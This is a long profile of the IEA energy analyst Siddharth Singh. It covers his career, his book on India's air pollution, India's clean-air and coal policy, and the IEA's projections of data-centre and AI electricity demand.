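# Siddharth Singh: Energy Analyst and Co-lead of the International Energy Agency's Work on Energy and AI

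## Career, from Delhi to the International Energy Agency

Siddharth Singh is an Indian energy analyst at the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris that publishes energy data, projections and policy advice. He wrote *The Great Smog of India* (2018), a book about India's air pollution. He and his colleague Thomas Spencer were the lead authors on the IEA's two special reports on energy and artificial intelligence, published in April 2025 and April 2026. He came to that subject after years of work on India's energy system, energy investment and air quality.

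### The agency and its units

Industrialised countries, most of them big energy importers, set up the IEA in November 1974, the year after several Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States and other countries that supported Israel in the 1973 war. Some spot prices had risen to as much as six times their earlier level. Jayakumar, Chambers and Singh tell this history in *India and the International Energy Agency* (2023), a policy brief for the Centre for Social and Economic Progress, an Indian think tank. All three worked for the IEA when they wrote it, and the brief ends by calling for closer ties between the agency and India. Each IEA member still has to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports, and members can release those stocks together in a crisis. But most of what the agency publishes today is analysis, covering every fuel and technology.

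The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) lists 32 member countries and 13 association countries. The agency created association status, which is looser than membership, in 2015 for large emerging economies. India has held it since 2017.

The agency's flagship publication is the *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report on how energy supply and demand may develop. The series also includes special reports on single subjects, and most of Singh's credits are in this series. The projections are scenarios, in which the modellers set assumptions about policy, economic growth and technology and work out what follows. For example, the IEA's *India Energy Outlook 2021* includes four scenarios that differ mainly in how long the pandemic lasts and how far India goes with its energy and climate policies. The team wrote that none was a forecast. In its work on data centres, the agency calls its central projection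 the Base Case.

People often confuse two units that are common in this work. A gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, measures power, the rate at which something produces or uses electricity. A terawatt-hour (TWh), or a trillion watt-hours, measures energy, the total produced or used over time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a machine that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. This is a maximum, because hardly anything runs at full power all year. India's target of 450 GW of renewable capacity by 2030 would generate less than 450 times 8.76 TWh a year, since solar panels produce nothing at night.

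In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2026), Singh gave the IEA's projection that the world's data centres will use close to 1,000 TWh of electricity a year by 2030, more than all of Japan uses. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average draw of about 114 GW.

A data centre is a building that houses computer servers and the equipment that cools and powers them. The IEA distinguishes AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of servers built around accelerators. Accelerators are specialised chips, such as GPUs, that do the parallel calculations AI needs.

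### Delhi, London, Oslo and Germany

Singh has a bachelor's degree in economics from the University of Delhi and a master's in international studies and diplomacy from SOAS, University of London. Both degrees are listed in Fair Observer's *Siddharth Singh*, an undated contributor page from early in his career, and in Penguin's author note for his book *The Great Smog of India* (2022 in the current edition). Neither gives the years he received them. He probably started work around 2011 or 2012. E4C's *Debriefing note*, which students at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris wrote after he gave a talk, credits him with 14 years of experience, and the talk seems to date from after the IEA's 2025 report.

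Fair Observer's contributor page lists Singh as an analyst at Trusted Sources, a consultancy on emerging markets, and at The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI), a research institute in New Delhi. The wording suggests he held both jobs at once, but he may have held them one after the other, and the page doesn't show which came first.

In 2016 the Wuppertal Institute, a German research institute for climate and energy policy, announced that Singh would join it from TERI. His projects in Delhi dealt with the risks to seaborne oil and gas trade in Asia and with bringing electricity to rural India.

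He went to Germany on a German Chancellor Fellowship, which the Humboldt Foundation awards to prospective leaders from abroad. He planned to spend a year studying the German energy transition and drawing lessons for India. He wanted to know how energy-intensive industries had changed with the transition, what the economy had gained and lost, and whether the communities likely to feel the effects would accept them.

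The institute expected Singh in November 2016, but a Humboldt Foundation record that matches him by year, host institute and later employer dates the start of the sponsorship to 1 October. Both dates can be right if the funding began a month before the research. The location is also slightly unclear, because the foundation places his host, Manfred Fischedick, in Wuppertal, while Penguin places Singh's time at the institute in Berlin. Presumably he worked in a Berlin office of the same institute, and the "Berlin" job in his later biographies is the same fellowship.

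Penguin lists the Fridtjof Nansen Institute in Oslo, which studies the international politics of energy, resources and the environment, among Singh's former workplaces but gives no date. The institute publishes the names of its staff, master's students and guest researchers every year, and Singh is not listed in its *Annual Report 2014* or *Annual Report 2015*. He was therefore probably there before 2014 or after 2015, unless his arrangement was too informal to be listed.

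He was working in Delhi by November 2018, when his book went on sale. Dialogue Earth's *Tackling the great smog of India* (2018) introduced him as having a background in energy, mobility and climate policy, and quoted the opening of his acknowledgements: "I am not an environmentalist." The interview did not name an employer.

### Credits at the IEA

Siddharth Singh is a common name in India, so it is important to check that the sources describe the same person. The Innovator says the IEA analyst wrote *The Great Smog of India*, and Penguin's author note for the book lists the SOAS degree, TERI and the fellowship. It is less clear when he joined the agency. Neither Penguin nor Dialogue Earth mentions the IEA, and his first dated credit there is from 2021, so he most likely joined between late 2018 and early 2021.

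That first credit was for *India Energy Outlook 2021*, a study of how India's energy system might develop to 2040. Singh and Peter Zeniewski co-ordinated the work and were its lead authors. Tim Gould, then head of the agency's division for energy supply and investment outlooks, designed and directed it. In the foreword, Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, thanked Zeniewski "in Paris" and Singh "in Delhi".

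Several people on that team later worked with Singh on the AI reports. For the earlier report, Davide D'Ambrosio and Brent Wanner worked on the power sector. Thomas Spencer led on energy demand and industry while at TERI, Singh's old institute, where he modelled how India's grid would cope with more wind and solar power. He joined the IEA in 2021, according to his MWC Barcelona speaker biography, *Thomas Spencer*. Singh had left TERI for Germany five years earlier, and it is unknown whether the two overlapped there.

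Singh may not have been an employee at this stage. *IEA's Siddharth Singh* (Sarkar, 2021), a December 2021 interview for the trade magazine Autocar Professional, described him as a consultant with the agency. A month earlier, the American radio programme The World had introduced him in *New Delhi smog ‘an absolute nightmare’* (2021) as an energy and climate analyst and the author of the book, and the segment's summary did not mention the IEA. In the 2023 brief on India and the IEA, he gave his affiliation as the Energy Investments Unit of the *World Energy Outlook*.

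The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* for 2024 credits him as co-lead on Chapter 6 with Yasmine Arsalane, who also worked on the power sector. The acknowledgements identify the chapter only by number, so the credit is better evidence of his standing in the team than of what he worked on. Spencer's credit in the same volume is for China.

Singh's work turned to AI in 2024, when he and Spencer led the writing of *What the data centre and AI boom could mean for the energy sector* (Spencer and Singh, 2024), a commentary for the agency's website. The IEA had published projections of data centre electricity use as early as 2017, in a special report on digitalisation, but it launched a large set of activities on energy and AI only in 2024. Singh's fellowship in Germany ran into 2017, and none of his later credits places him in a digitalisation team. His documented posts are in outlook and investment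 work, and he seems to have come to AI through that work, as a new source of electricity demand to be analysed in the same way as steel or air conditioning.

In December 2024 the agency held a conference on energy and AI in Paris with more than 500 people, and in April 2025 it published *Energy and AI*. Birol thanks Spencer and Singh by name in the foreword. The two also presented the findings in an episode of the agency's podcast, which the IEA announced in *New episode of Everything Energy podcast*. Later in 2025 Singh returned to the agency's flagship report. *World Energy Outlook 2025* (Bouckaert, McGlade and colleagues, 2025) lists him among eight "other main authors", below the three people who led the modelling and analysis.

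A second AI report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026), followed on 16 April 2026, only a year after the first. Singh told The Innovator that the agency does not usually produce special reports on the same sector so close together, but did so because AI was moving so fast. The interview describes him as co-lead of the whole workstream and places him in the Office of the Chief Energy Economist. Gould held that title in the 2025 *Outlook*, so if he still does, Singh works for the man who directed the India report.

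### Who writes an IEA report

"Lead author" means something different on an IEA report from what it means on a book. The acknowledgements that Spencer, Singh and colleagues print in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* set out the division of labour in some detail. Laura Cozzi, the agency's Director for Sustainability, Technology and Outlooks, designed and directed the report. Spencer and Singh were "lead authors and co-ordinators". Under them came 15 "lead authors of the analysis", each with a topic:

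- D'Ambrosio had data centre demand and efficiency, and Vincent Jacamon the modelling of data centre demand.
- Julie Dallard and Max Schoenfisch had onsite power, meaning electricity that a data centre generates for itself.
- Ryota Taniguchi had the ways in which operators buy their power, and Wanner electricity systems more broadly.
- The other nine covered subjects such as electricity prices, investment, economic growth and the geography of data centres.

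The 2025 report had a similar structure but only six lead authors. D'Ambrosio and Jacamon again covered data centre demand, Hugh Hopewell and Alex Martinos covered the use of AI to run the energy sector better, Nicholas Salmon covered innovation, and Wanner covered electricity supply. About two dozen key contributors supported them. The figure for AI's future electricity use that people cite as Singh's therefore came from other people's modelling. Singh helped to decide which questions the report would address and how to combine the answers. The credits don't show how much of the text he drafted himself.

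The 2026 report also lists 30 outside peer reviewers who commented on drafts. They include officials from Canada, France, the European Commission and elsewhere, researchers such as Jonathan Koomey who have studied computing's energy use for years, and employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and the chip maker NVIDIA. In 2025, the agency said it could not have completed the work without the support of organisations including Google and Microsoft.

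Companies that build and fill data centres therefore get to comment on the agency's account of data centres. The agency has a decent reason to let them, since they hold much of the data and publish little of it. According to the students' note on Singh's talk, for example, the agency ran AI models on its own servers to measure how much energy they used to generate text and video. It then asked AI companies about the results and lowered its figures to allow for the companies' better-optimised machines. The correction may well have made the figures more accurate, but part of it rests on what the industry told the agency.

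Both AI reports carry a notice that they reflect the views of the IEA Secretariat, the agency's staff, and not necessarily those of any member country or funder. Not every statement in them should be read as Singh's personal belief.

His interviews as an IEA analyst fall somewhere in between. In his interview with The Innovator, he sometimes passed on the agency's results, using phrases such as "our Base Case" and "we estimate". Other answers had no agency figure behind them, such as when he said that technology companies should be more open about their energy use. He was representing the agency throughout and probably would not have said anything it disagreed with. By contrast, he wrote *The Great Smog of India* alone, under his own name, and apparently before he had any connection with the IEA.

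## Air pollution and energy in India

Singh got the idea for *The Great Smog of India* when he woke one night and wrote himself a note to tell India's economic and energy history through its air pollution. He described this in an interview with Platform about the book, *Siddharth Singh The Great Smog of India*, and added that paywalls and jargon kept most of the research from the public. His main argument is that India's dirty air has many sources, none of them dominant, and that the country's politics and administration handle such problems badly.

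### The argument of the book

The book is mostly about particulate matter, tiny solid or liquid particles in the air. PM10 includes particles up to 10 micrometres across, while PM2.5 includes only those up to 2.5 micrometres, which get deeper into the lungs and sometimes into the blood. Alam (2021), in *Alam on Siddharth Singh’s The Great Smog of India*, cites the book's figure of 1.1 million deaths from air pollution in 2015 and its warning that the toll could triple by 2050.

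India's air pollution comes from power stations, factories, vehicles, farms and burning rubbish. The role of dust surprised Singh. India has less industry than Europe, uses less energy and has fewer vehicles, but its air is worse. Singh told HuffPost India that dust was one of the key reasons. People cause much of this dust through brick kilns, uncovered building sites, badly finished roads and heavy ploughing that loosens the topsoil.

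Farm fires add to the smog every autumn. Singh traced them to the Green Revolution, when India adopted high-yielding seeds and farmers in the north began to grow both rice and wheat each year. They harvest the rice around mid-October and have only about 15 days to clear the stubble before they sow wheat. Cheap labour is hard to find, so they burn the stubble.

Singh concluded that no single measure would be enough. Each sector can cut its pollution only so far before the costs become serious, and he thought even a 10% overall reduction would take a huge effort. His slogan was "all of the above". His account implies that India has to act in several sectors, but the slogan doesn't help a government with little money decide where to start.

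Singh attributes the lack of action partly to how widely the losses from air pollution are spread. Everyone notices when a hundred people lose their jobs, but a 5% fall in productivity across the economy is hard to see, even though the loss is much larger. He told Dialogue Earth that no Indian politician had ever lost an election over air pollution, though some had lost over jobs or the price of onions.

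The people with the most influence can buy some protection from the pollution. Singh saw two or three air purifiers in one bureaucrat's office, and companies, embassies and private schools were installing them too. He compared this to tap water, where demand for a safe public supply faded once the well-off had filters. But purifiers protect people for perhaps sixteen hours a day, so he thought the privileged still had good reason to panic. He singled out the 10,000 or so people who run the Delhi half marathon in the smog.

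City governments, states, national ministries, courts and regulators all have some authority over air quality, and each can blame someone else. Carmakers blame crop fires, and farmers in Punjab blame Delhi's SUVs. India also has separate ministries for coal, for oil and gas, for renewables and for the environment, which Singh thought made it hard to plan energy as a whole.

Singh wanted one national policy and one body with the power to coordinate the centre and the states. Top elected leaders would sit on the body and meet every few months. He told HuffPost India that he usually opposed creating new institutions but thought this emergency justified one.

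Leaders who gain no votes from clean air have little reason to give such a coordinating body real power. Singh proposed copying Swachh Bharat, a national cleanliness campaign that appeals to pride and tourism, and setting measurable goals that every party could support. That might work, but only if politicians respond to the new framing. Lack of coordination may not be the only problem, either. Alam notes that the book cites a report by the Centre for Policy Research, an Indian think tank, which also blames weak regulators, lenient standards and poor enforcement. A coordinating body would not fix those by itself.

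### Beijing, Delhi and the deaths from coal

Singh treated other cities more as inspiration than as models. Partly to avoid losing face at the 2008 Olympics, China cleaned up Beijing's air by moving factories out and switching heating from coal to natural gas. Some schools went without heat in winter until the switch was complete. Singh thought that would be impossible in India, which in any case had no single change as easy to make. Delhi had already moved its public transport to natural gas in 2001. But India could copy the way China framed the problem, as a campaign for blue skies with support from top leaders.

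The book also compares India with London and Los Angeles. Dialogue Earth's interviewer concluded from the comparison that change takes years, and Singh agreed. When HuffPost India asked whether Delhi could rely on public transport, as Los Angeles and Paris had, he replied that its buses and trains were already full and that the city would need many more of both to carry another million passengers.

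He wrote so much about Delhi because he saw it as a "sandbox", or test bed. It has the best data, and its authorities have tried many measures, including firecracker bans and the "odd-even" scheme, which restricts private cars. If researchers can work out what helped in Delhi, other cities can copy it. But Delhi has monitors, courts and activists that smaller cities lack, so a measure that works there may fail elsewhere.

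Singh compared coal with nuclear power to show how unevenly people judge risks. He told Dialogue Earth that coal kills 170,000 Indians a year, not counting accidents, and told HuffPost India that the figure was over 150,000. Both times he cited a study without naming it. He argued that India would shut down nuclear power if it killed even a fraction as many people.

His point about attitudes is a good one, but the totals exaggerate the difference between the two fuels, because India gets far more of its energy from coal than from nuclear power and his figure covers all uses of coal, including in industry. Deaths per unit of electricity would be a fairer measure. He acknowledged that nuclear plants are slow and expensive to build, and didn't present nuclear power as the solution. But he said that without energy storage, India needed something to back up wind and solar power and had few options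 besides coal and nuclear.

### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers liked the book's breadth and plain style. Chawla (2018), in *Clearing the Air*, praised its integrated view of the problem and found it balanced in tone yet terrifying. Chawla, who worked at the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, a Delhi research institute, also wrote that the book did not add much to existing research. This is only a mild criticism, because Singh had set out to explain other people's findings. Ghosh (2018), in *Silent politics of air pollution*, valued the book's attention to political economy.

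The harshest review, Purple Pencil Project's *The Great Smog of India by Siddharth Singh*, gave the book 3.25 out of 5. The reviewer, Prakruti Maniar, loved the chapter on administration but found the book repetitive. Her main complaint was that Singh wrote for well-off readers who had escaped the pollution, while she lived beside a metro construction site in Mumbai and struggled to breathe. She also thought he had missed a chance to make air pollution an election issue.

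Singh could reply that he wrote for the privileged because they have the clout to demand change. Maniar's second point is harder to answer. She said he gave readers little idea of what to do, as citizens and voters, about the lack of electoral pressure, which he had identified as a central cause.

### The 2018 forecast

In the Dialogue Earth interview, Singh said real change would take "maybe a decade", though India could probably get rid of the worst days. He didn't define real change. A decade from the interview ends in late 2028.

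India has since adopted versions of both things he asked for. In 2019 it launched the National Clean Air Programme, which covers 130 cities and several sectors. *Assessment of Changes in Air Quality since the National Clean Air Programme* (Sekar, 2026) gives the original target as a 20–30% cut in both PM10 and PM2.5 from 2017 levels by 2024. In 2022 the government changed this to a cut of up to 40% in PM10, or meeting the national standard, by 2025–26. The new target leaves out PM2.5, the more dangerous of the two. Road and construction dust makes up around 40–50% of PM10 in most cities, so a city can make progress toward the target by controlling dust while doing much less about smoke and exhaust.

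Parliament created the Commission for Air Quality Management in 2021. It can issue directions to Delhi and the neighbouring states, which makes it the closest thing to the coordinating body Singh proposed. But it covers only the region around the capital, and it is a statutory regulator, whereas he wanted a forum of top elected leaders.

According to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Path to Blue Skies* (2026), a government summary, PM10 levels in 2025–26 were lower than in 2017–18 in 108 of the programme's 130 cities. They had fallen by more than 40% in 26 cities, and 14 cities met the national standard. These two groups may overlap, so at most 40 cities, fewer than a third, reached the revised target.

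The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), an independent research group, got similar results from the 96 cities with enough data. In *Ghaziabad recorded highest PM10 pollution in 2025-26*, Down To Earth reported that 79 had improved, 27 of them by over 40%, but 14 had got worse and 89 still broke the national limit. In *Tracing the Hazy Air 2026* (2026), CREA also counted 28 cities in the programme without a continuous monitoring station.

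Delhi's average PM10 fell slowly, from 241 micrograms per cubic metre in 2017–18 to 203 in 2024–25, according to an official affidavit covered in The Patriot's *Delhi achieved 16% PM10 reduction during 2022-2025 under NCAP*. That was a 16% cut against a target of 22%. CREA's figure for 2025–26 is 201, still more than three times the national standard.

Delhi's air improved in 2026. Its air quality index, which runs from 0 to 500 and reflects the worst pollutant, averaged 299 in November. Hindustan Times' *No 'severe' air day in Delhi this Nov* (2026) reported that no day that month reached the "severe" band above 400, the first such November since the official bulletin began in 2015. PM2.5 averaged 77 micrograms per cubic metre from January to late November, down from 85 in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi records lowest average AQI for Nov since 2018* (2026).

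This fits Singh's prediction about the worst days, but it is only one November, and the rest of winter is still to come. Outlook India's *Delhi Records Cleanest November Since 2015, AQI Still ‘Poor’ At 286* (2026) credited favourable weather. The monitoring network also grew from 39 to 59 stations during the year, according to the minister quoted in NYOOOZ's *Delhi records no severe AQI day in November, minister says* (2026). If the new stations are in cleaner places, they would lower the city's average even with no change in the air.

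The record on crop fires supports his view that tackling any single sector won't be enough. The government counts 93% fewer stubble fires in Punjab in 2025 than in 2021, and 91% fewer in Haryana, after giving farmers more than 350,000 machines to deal with the residue. If those counts are right, India has nearly eliminated one of the most notorious sources of the smog. Delhi's yearly PM10 average has still fallen only a little, which isn't too surprising, since the fires last only a few weeks each year. Singh was probably right that change would be slow, but his timeline of a decade now looks too short for Delhi.

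### Coal and the *India Energy Outlook 2021*

Coal is India's main source of electricity and one of its main sources of air pollution. In the IEA's *India Energy Outlook 2021*, Singh and his colleagues projected that in every scenario, India's energy demand would grow more than any other country's by 2040. To meet electricity demand, India would need to add a power system the size of the European Union's over twenty years.

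They expected solar power to supply much of this. In the Stated Policies Scenario, which follows existing and announced policies, coal's share of electricity falls from close to 70% to just over 30% by 2040, while solar's rises from less than 4% to about the same level. The team also projected that by 2030 new solar plants with batteries would be cheaper than existing coal plants. That weakens Singh's 2018 argument that a lack of storage left India dependent on coal or nuclear power for backup.

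Coal's share of India's electricity can fall without India burning much less coal. If the share halves while total generation doubles, coal plants produce as much electricity as before. In Singh's IEA slides for a February 2021 transport workshop, emissions from power generation level off in this scenario, but industry and transport raise India's total emissions by 50% by 2040.

Discussing the results with Sarkar that December, Singh put coal's current share at about three-quarters, a little above the report's figure, and its 2040 share at one-third under existing and announced policies. In the Sustainable Development Scenario, which puts India on course for net zero emissions, coal would have to fall to as little as 5%. He thought India's agreement to "phase down" coal at that year's climate summit was significant, given how little coal the country uses per person, but said the phase-down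 would succeed only if renewables grew quickly.

India had also just announced a target of net zero by 2070, which Singh called challenging but possibly within reach. To meet it, clean energy investment would have to grow fivefold, to more than $150 billion a year by the end of the decade, and about half of the vehicles sold by then would have to be electric. The *Outlook* came out months before India set this target, so the estimate must come from later work.

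Singh put walking, cycling and public transport ahead of electric cars. India was on course to add 300 million vehicles by 2040, and he wanted better cities and railways to reduce demand for them. Electric vehicles also bring less benefit when their electricity comes from coal. He warned in his slides that they could raise emissions of sulphur dioxide, a harmful gas from burning coal, unless India cleaned up its power stations at the same time.

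More recently, he told the asset manager Amundi that coal would remain India's largest source of electricity "for the coming decade", while renewables grew steadily. Amundi quoted him in *Will India’s policy push create the de risked clean energy opportunities*, an undated article that uses full-year 2025 figures, so the decade he meant probably ends around 2036.

This statement agrees with the Stated Policies Scenario, in which solar catches up with coal only around 2040, so coal can lose share every year and still be the largest source until then. But it fits badly with the Sustainable Development Scenario, in which solar catches up sooner and coal is almost gone by 2040. Singh seems to expect a path closer to the one India was already on in 2021 than to the one the IEA recommended for the climate. Coal generation fell by 3% in 2025, according to Amundi, but one year is too little to show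 a lasting decline.

His investment figures are harder to compare because they cover different spending and periods. His 2021 figure of $150 billion was for a single year at the end of the decade, and it included clean power plants, storage, grids, efficiency, electrification and new fuels such as green hydrogen. He later told Amundi that India needs $1.3 trillion over the next decade to stay on track for net zero, an average of $130 billion a year, but this covers only clean power plants, storage and grids. The two estimates are therefore compatible, and the newer one may well imply a higher total cost.

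## How much electricity AI will use

In the two reports that Singh co-led, the IEA projects that the world's data centres, including those that do no AI work, will roughly double their electricity use between 2025 and 2030 but will still use only about 3% of the world's electricity. It expects AI-focused data centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, a little under half of the data-centre total and more than three times what they used in 2025.

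### The projection from 2024 to 2026

In their October 2024 commentary, Spencer and Singh treated data centres as a small part of the growth in world electricity demand, but one that could strain local grids. Data centres used about 415 TWh that year. Six months later, in *Energy and AI*, the IEA projected in its Base Case that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) mistakenly reported this as about 3% of global "energy". The error is large because the IEA's 3% refers to electricity, which meets only about a fifth of the world's final energy demand.

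In April 2026 Spencer and colleagues started from a newer estimate, 485 TWh in 2025, and projected 950 TWh in 2030, almost the same as before. The *World Energy Outlook 2026* followed in November. Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026) gave its figure as roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 in the Stated Policies Scenario. The small increase may be mostly rounding, since Singh himself had described the earlier projection as "close to 1,000". Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, also noted that the *Outlook*'s main scenarios had changed little in a year. The agency's central figure for 2030 has therefore moved by about 6% at most since April 2025, while AI companies' spending plans grew greatly.

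The agency expects world electricity use to rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. On those figures, data centres' share of the total rises by about two-thirds in five years, from 1.7% to 2.8%, which rounds to the 3% share. Data centres account for a little under 9% of the growth in electricity use, less than industry, electric vehicles and cooling combined.

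### From servers to terawatt-hours

The agency's modellers start from shipments of servers, since servers are the main users of electricity in a data centre. They take figures for past shipments and forecasts for the next five years from the IT industry, including the research firm Omdia. Accelerators matter most because they draw so much power. In the Base Case, annual shipments of accelerators grow by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030.

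To convert shipments into electricity use, the modellers have to work out how many servers are still running, how much power each can draw and how hard it works (its utilisation), and then add the electricity for cooling and other overheads. Engineers usually express the overhead as power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is a site's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computing equipment. The best large data centres have a PUE of about 1.1 to 1.2, and older ones 1.5 to 1.7. A site that went from 1.6 to 1.2 would use a quarter less electricity for the same computing.

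In the Base Case, operators add around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030. Running at full power for a year, one year's additions would use 20 × 8.76 TWh, or about 175 TWh, not counting cooling. That is more than all AI-focused data centres used in 2025, and three years of such additions would exceed the 465 TWh projected for 2030. The projection is lower because operators add fewer servers in the earlier years, rarely run them at full power, and retire old ones.

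Suppose the 20 GW ran at 60% of full power on average, in buildings with a PUE of 1.2. They would use 126 TWh a year. At 80%, they would use 168 TWh. Retirement matters even more in the long run. If operators added 20 GW every year and scrapped each server after four years, the fleet would level off at 80 GW. If they kept each server for six years, it would level off at 120 GW. The extra 40 GW could use up to 350 TWh a year, more than a third of what the IEA projects for all data centres in 2030. (The utilisation rates and lifetimes here are illustrations, not the agency's assumptions.)

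For the same reason, electricity use in AI-focused centres can more than triple while shipments only a little more than double. Electricity use depends on all the servers in operation, and their number keeps growing as long as new servers outnumber retired ones.

A big advantage of counting servers rather than planned buildings is that it avoids counting the same project more than once, which can happen when a developer applies to connect it at several sites. But the result depends heavily on the industry's shipment forecasts, which run only about five years ahead. If those forecasts are wrong, the IEA's central projection will probably be wrong in the same direction.

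### The four cases

The agency published the Base Case with three alternatives. The 2035 values below, and the Lift-Off value for 2030, come from the 2025 report.

- **Base Case:** current trends in AI, investment and supply bottlenecks continue. Data centres use about 950 TWh in 2030 and about 1,200 TWh in 2035.
- **Lift-Off:** people and companies adopt AI faster, and manufacturers and governments gradually clear the bottlenecks. Use triples between 2024 and 2030, to around 1,250 TWh, and passes 1,700 TWh in 2035.
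- **High Efficiency:** demand for AI and digital services is the same as in the Base Case, but developers use smaller and more efficient models and may move some computing out of data centres. Use is about 970 TWh in 2035.
- **Headwinds:** adoption is slower, AI companies struggle to earn a return, and local constraints delay construction. Use is about 700 TWh in 2035.

PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reported that even the highest case for 2035 is only about 4.4% of world electricity. The top of the 2035 range is more than twice the bottom, so those figures are much less certain than the headline number for 2030 might make them seem.

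In 2026 Spencer and colleagues kept all four cases but adjusted their timing. Lift-Off now stays closer to the Base Case in the next few years because of shortages. Headwinds and High Efficiency diverge from the Base Case later than before because so much investment is already under way. They also raised the possibility of an even higher case after 2030.

### How the projection did in 2025

Data centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with what the IEA had projected. Use in AI-focused centres grew by 50%.

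The Base Case includes a slowdown in the growth of data centres' electricity use, and a sharp one for AI-focused centres. Going from 485 to 950 TWh in five years takes growth of only about 14% a year. If growth stayed at 17%, data centres would use about 1,060 TWh in 2030, somewhat more than in the Base Case. AI-focused centres' use would a little more than triple in five years, which takes growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If it kept growing by 50% a year, it would pass the Base Case's 2030 figure in 2028.

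One year of agreement between projection and outcome isn't strong evidence, and the 2025 figure is an IEA estimate. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had not yet reported their electricity use for 2025 when the team wrote. The four companies together used 110 TWh in 2024, up 20% from the year before, though the team had to derive Amazon's figure from data on water. The match therefore partly shows that the agency's methods agree with each other, and company reports for 2025 would be a better test of the projection.

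### Will shortages hold demand back?

The best argument that the IEA's figure is too low is the amount of money going into data centres. The largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025. For 2026, the leading cloud companies and their newer rivals announced a 75% increase, to $715 billion. Satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. If developers built every commercial data centre now planned worldwide, capacity would at least double.

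But the Base Case already implies investment of $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, or $780 billion a year on average, so spending $715 billion in 2026 is roughly in line with it. A cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the computers. At that price, $715 billion would buy 14 to 18 GW, a little less than the 20 GW of servers a year in the Base Case. The spending would become evidence against the projection if it kept growing quickly in 2027 and 2028.

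Project pipelines are much weaker evidence, as Texas shows. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, keeps a queue of projects waiting for permission to connect to the grid. In December 2024, the large electricity users in the queue wanted 63 GW, about three-quarters of it for data centres. The total rose to 130 GW by April 2025 and to over 230 GW by January 2026, though Texas has never used more than 85 GW at once.

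Data centres accounted for about 160 GW of those requests, according to a figure the team took from the trade publication Utility Dive. Data centres drawing 160 GW all year would use 1,400 TWh, nearly 50% more than the IEA projects for all the world's data centres in 2030. The world's factories would need at least six years to make enough AI servers to fill them. Most of this capacity can't be in use by 2030, and some of the requests are probably speculative. Britain has a similar backlog. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* put the needs of 140 proposed British data centres at 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand.

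The six-year limit comes from memory chips. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much manufacturing capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Analysts estimate that memory makers can supply at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Chipmakers also need helium, and the war in the Middle East has cut supplies from Qatar, which produced about a third of the world's total.

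Electrical equipment is also in short supply. Buyers wait two to three years for a transformer and about five for a gas turbine, and in many places a grid connection takes five to ten years. Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

The IEA's projection may also be too high. The spending planned for 2026 will use up almost all the cash the big companies generate, so they increasingly have to borrow. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the newer cloud companies lost almost all the stock market value they had gained since March, as investors worried that spending was running ahead of revenue. China's president has warned against overinvestment in data centres, and developers there have cancelled many projects. If lenders lost confidence, something like the Headwinds Case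 would follow, no matter how many chips factories could make.

The shortages are a convincing reason to doubt a much higher figure for 2027, but a weaker reason to doubt one for 2030. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, and a transformer ordered in 2026 should arrive by 2029. High memory prices also give manufacturers a strong incentive to build factories. Slow grid connections seem the physical limit most likely to last into the next decade. If investment continues, demand in 2030 looks more likely to be above the Base Case than below it, though a financial shock could quickly reverse that.

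### Cheaper queries and heavier tasks

People often argue about AI's electricity use in terms of a single question to a chatbot, which uses very little. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI gave an average of 0.34 for ChatGPT. Google also reported that energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the 12 months to May 2025. More generally, Spencer and colleagues found that the energy needed for a given AI task had fallen at least tenfold a year.

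They then estimated how much electricity ordinary text queries could use in total. They assumed 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, and allowed a generous 1 watt-hour for each. That comes to about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use today.

This is a good argument against blaming chatbots for the growth in demand. If people kept using AI mainly for short text answers, it would also be a good argument that the IEA's projection is too high, because people can read only so much text. According to IEA slides from June 2026 based on the work of Spencer and colleagues, the electricity that data centres now use in a year could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

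But other uses need far more energy. Making a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much as a short text answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also use more. AI agents use more still, because they plan, use other software and check their results, often over many steps. The team's estimates run from 0.05 watt-hours for simple text from a medium-sized model to about 50 for an agent that uses reasoning, a thousandfold difference. These figures are rough. They cover only the GPUs, and the team based the agent estimate on a task with four to six calls to one openly available model. An agent that works for hours could use much more.

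At 50 watt-hours each, a billion agent tasks a day would use about 18 TWh a year. Agents would have to do more than 17 billion such tasks a day to account for all the projected growth in AI-focused data centres' electricity use, roughly 320 TWh a year, or 175 billion if the energy per task fell tenfold. For comparison, ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. Such volumes would be implausible if a person had to request and read each result, but agents can work continuously with nobody waiting for them.

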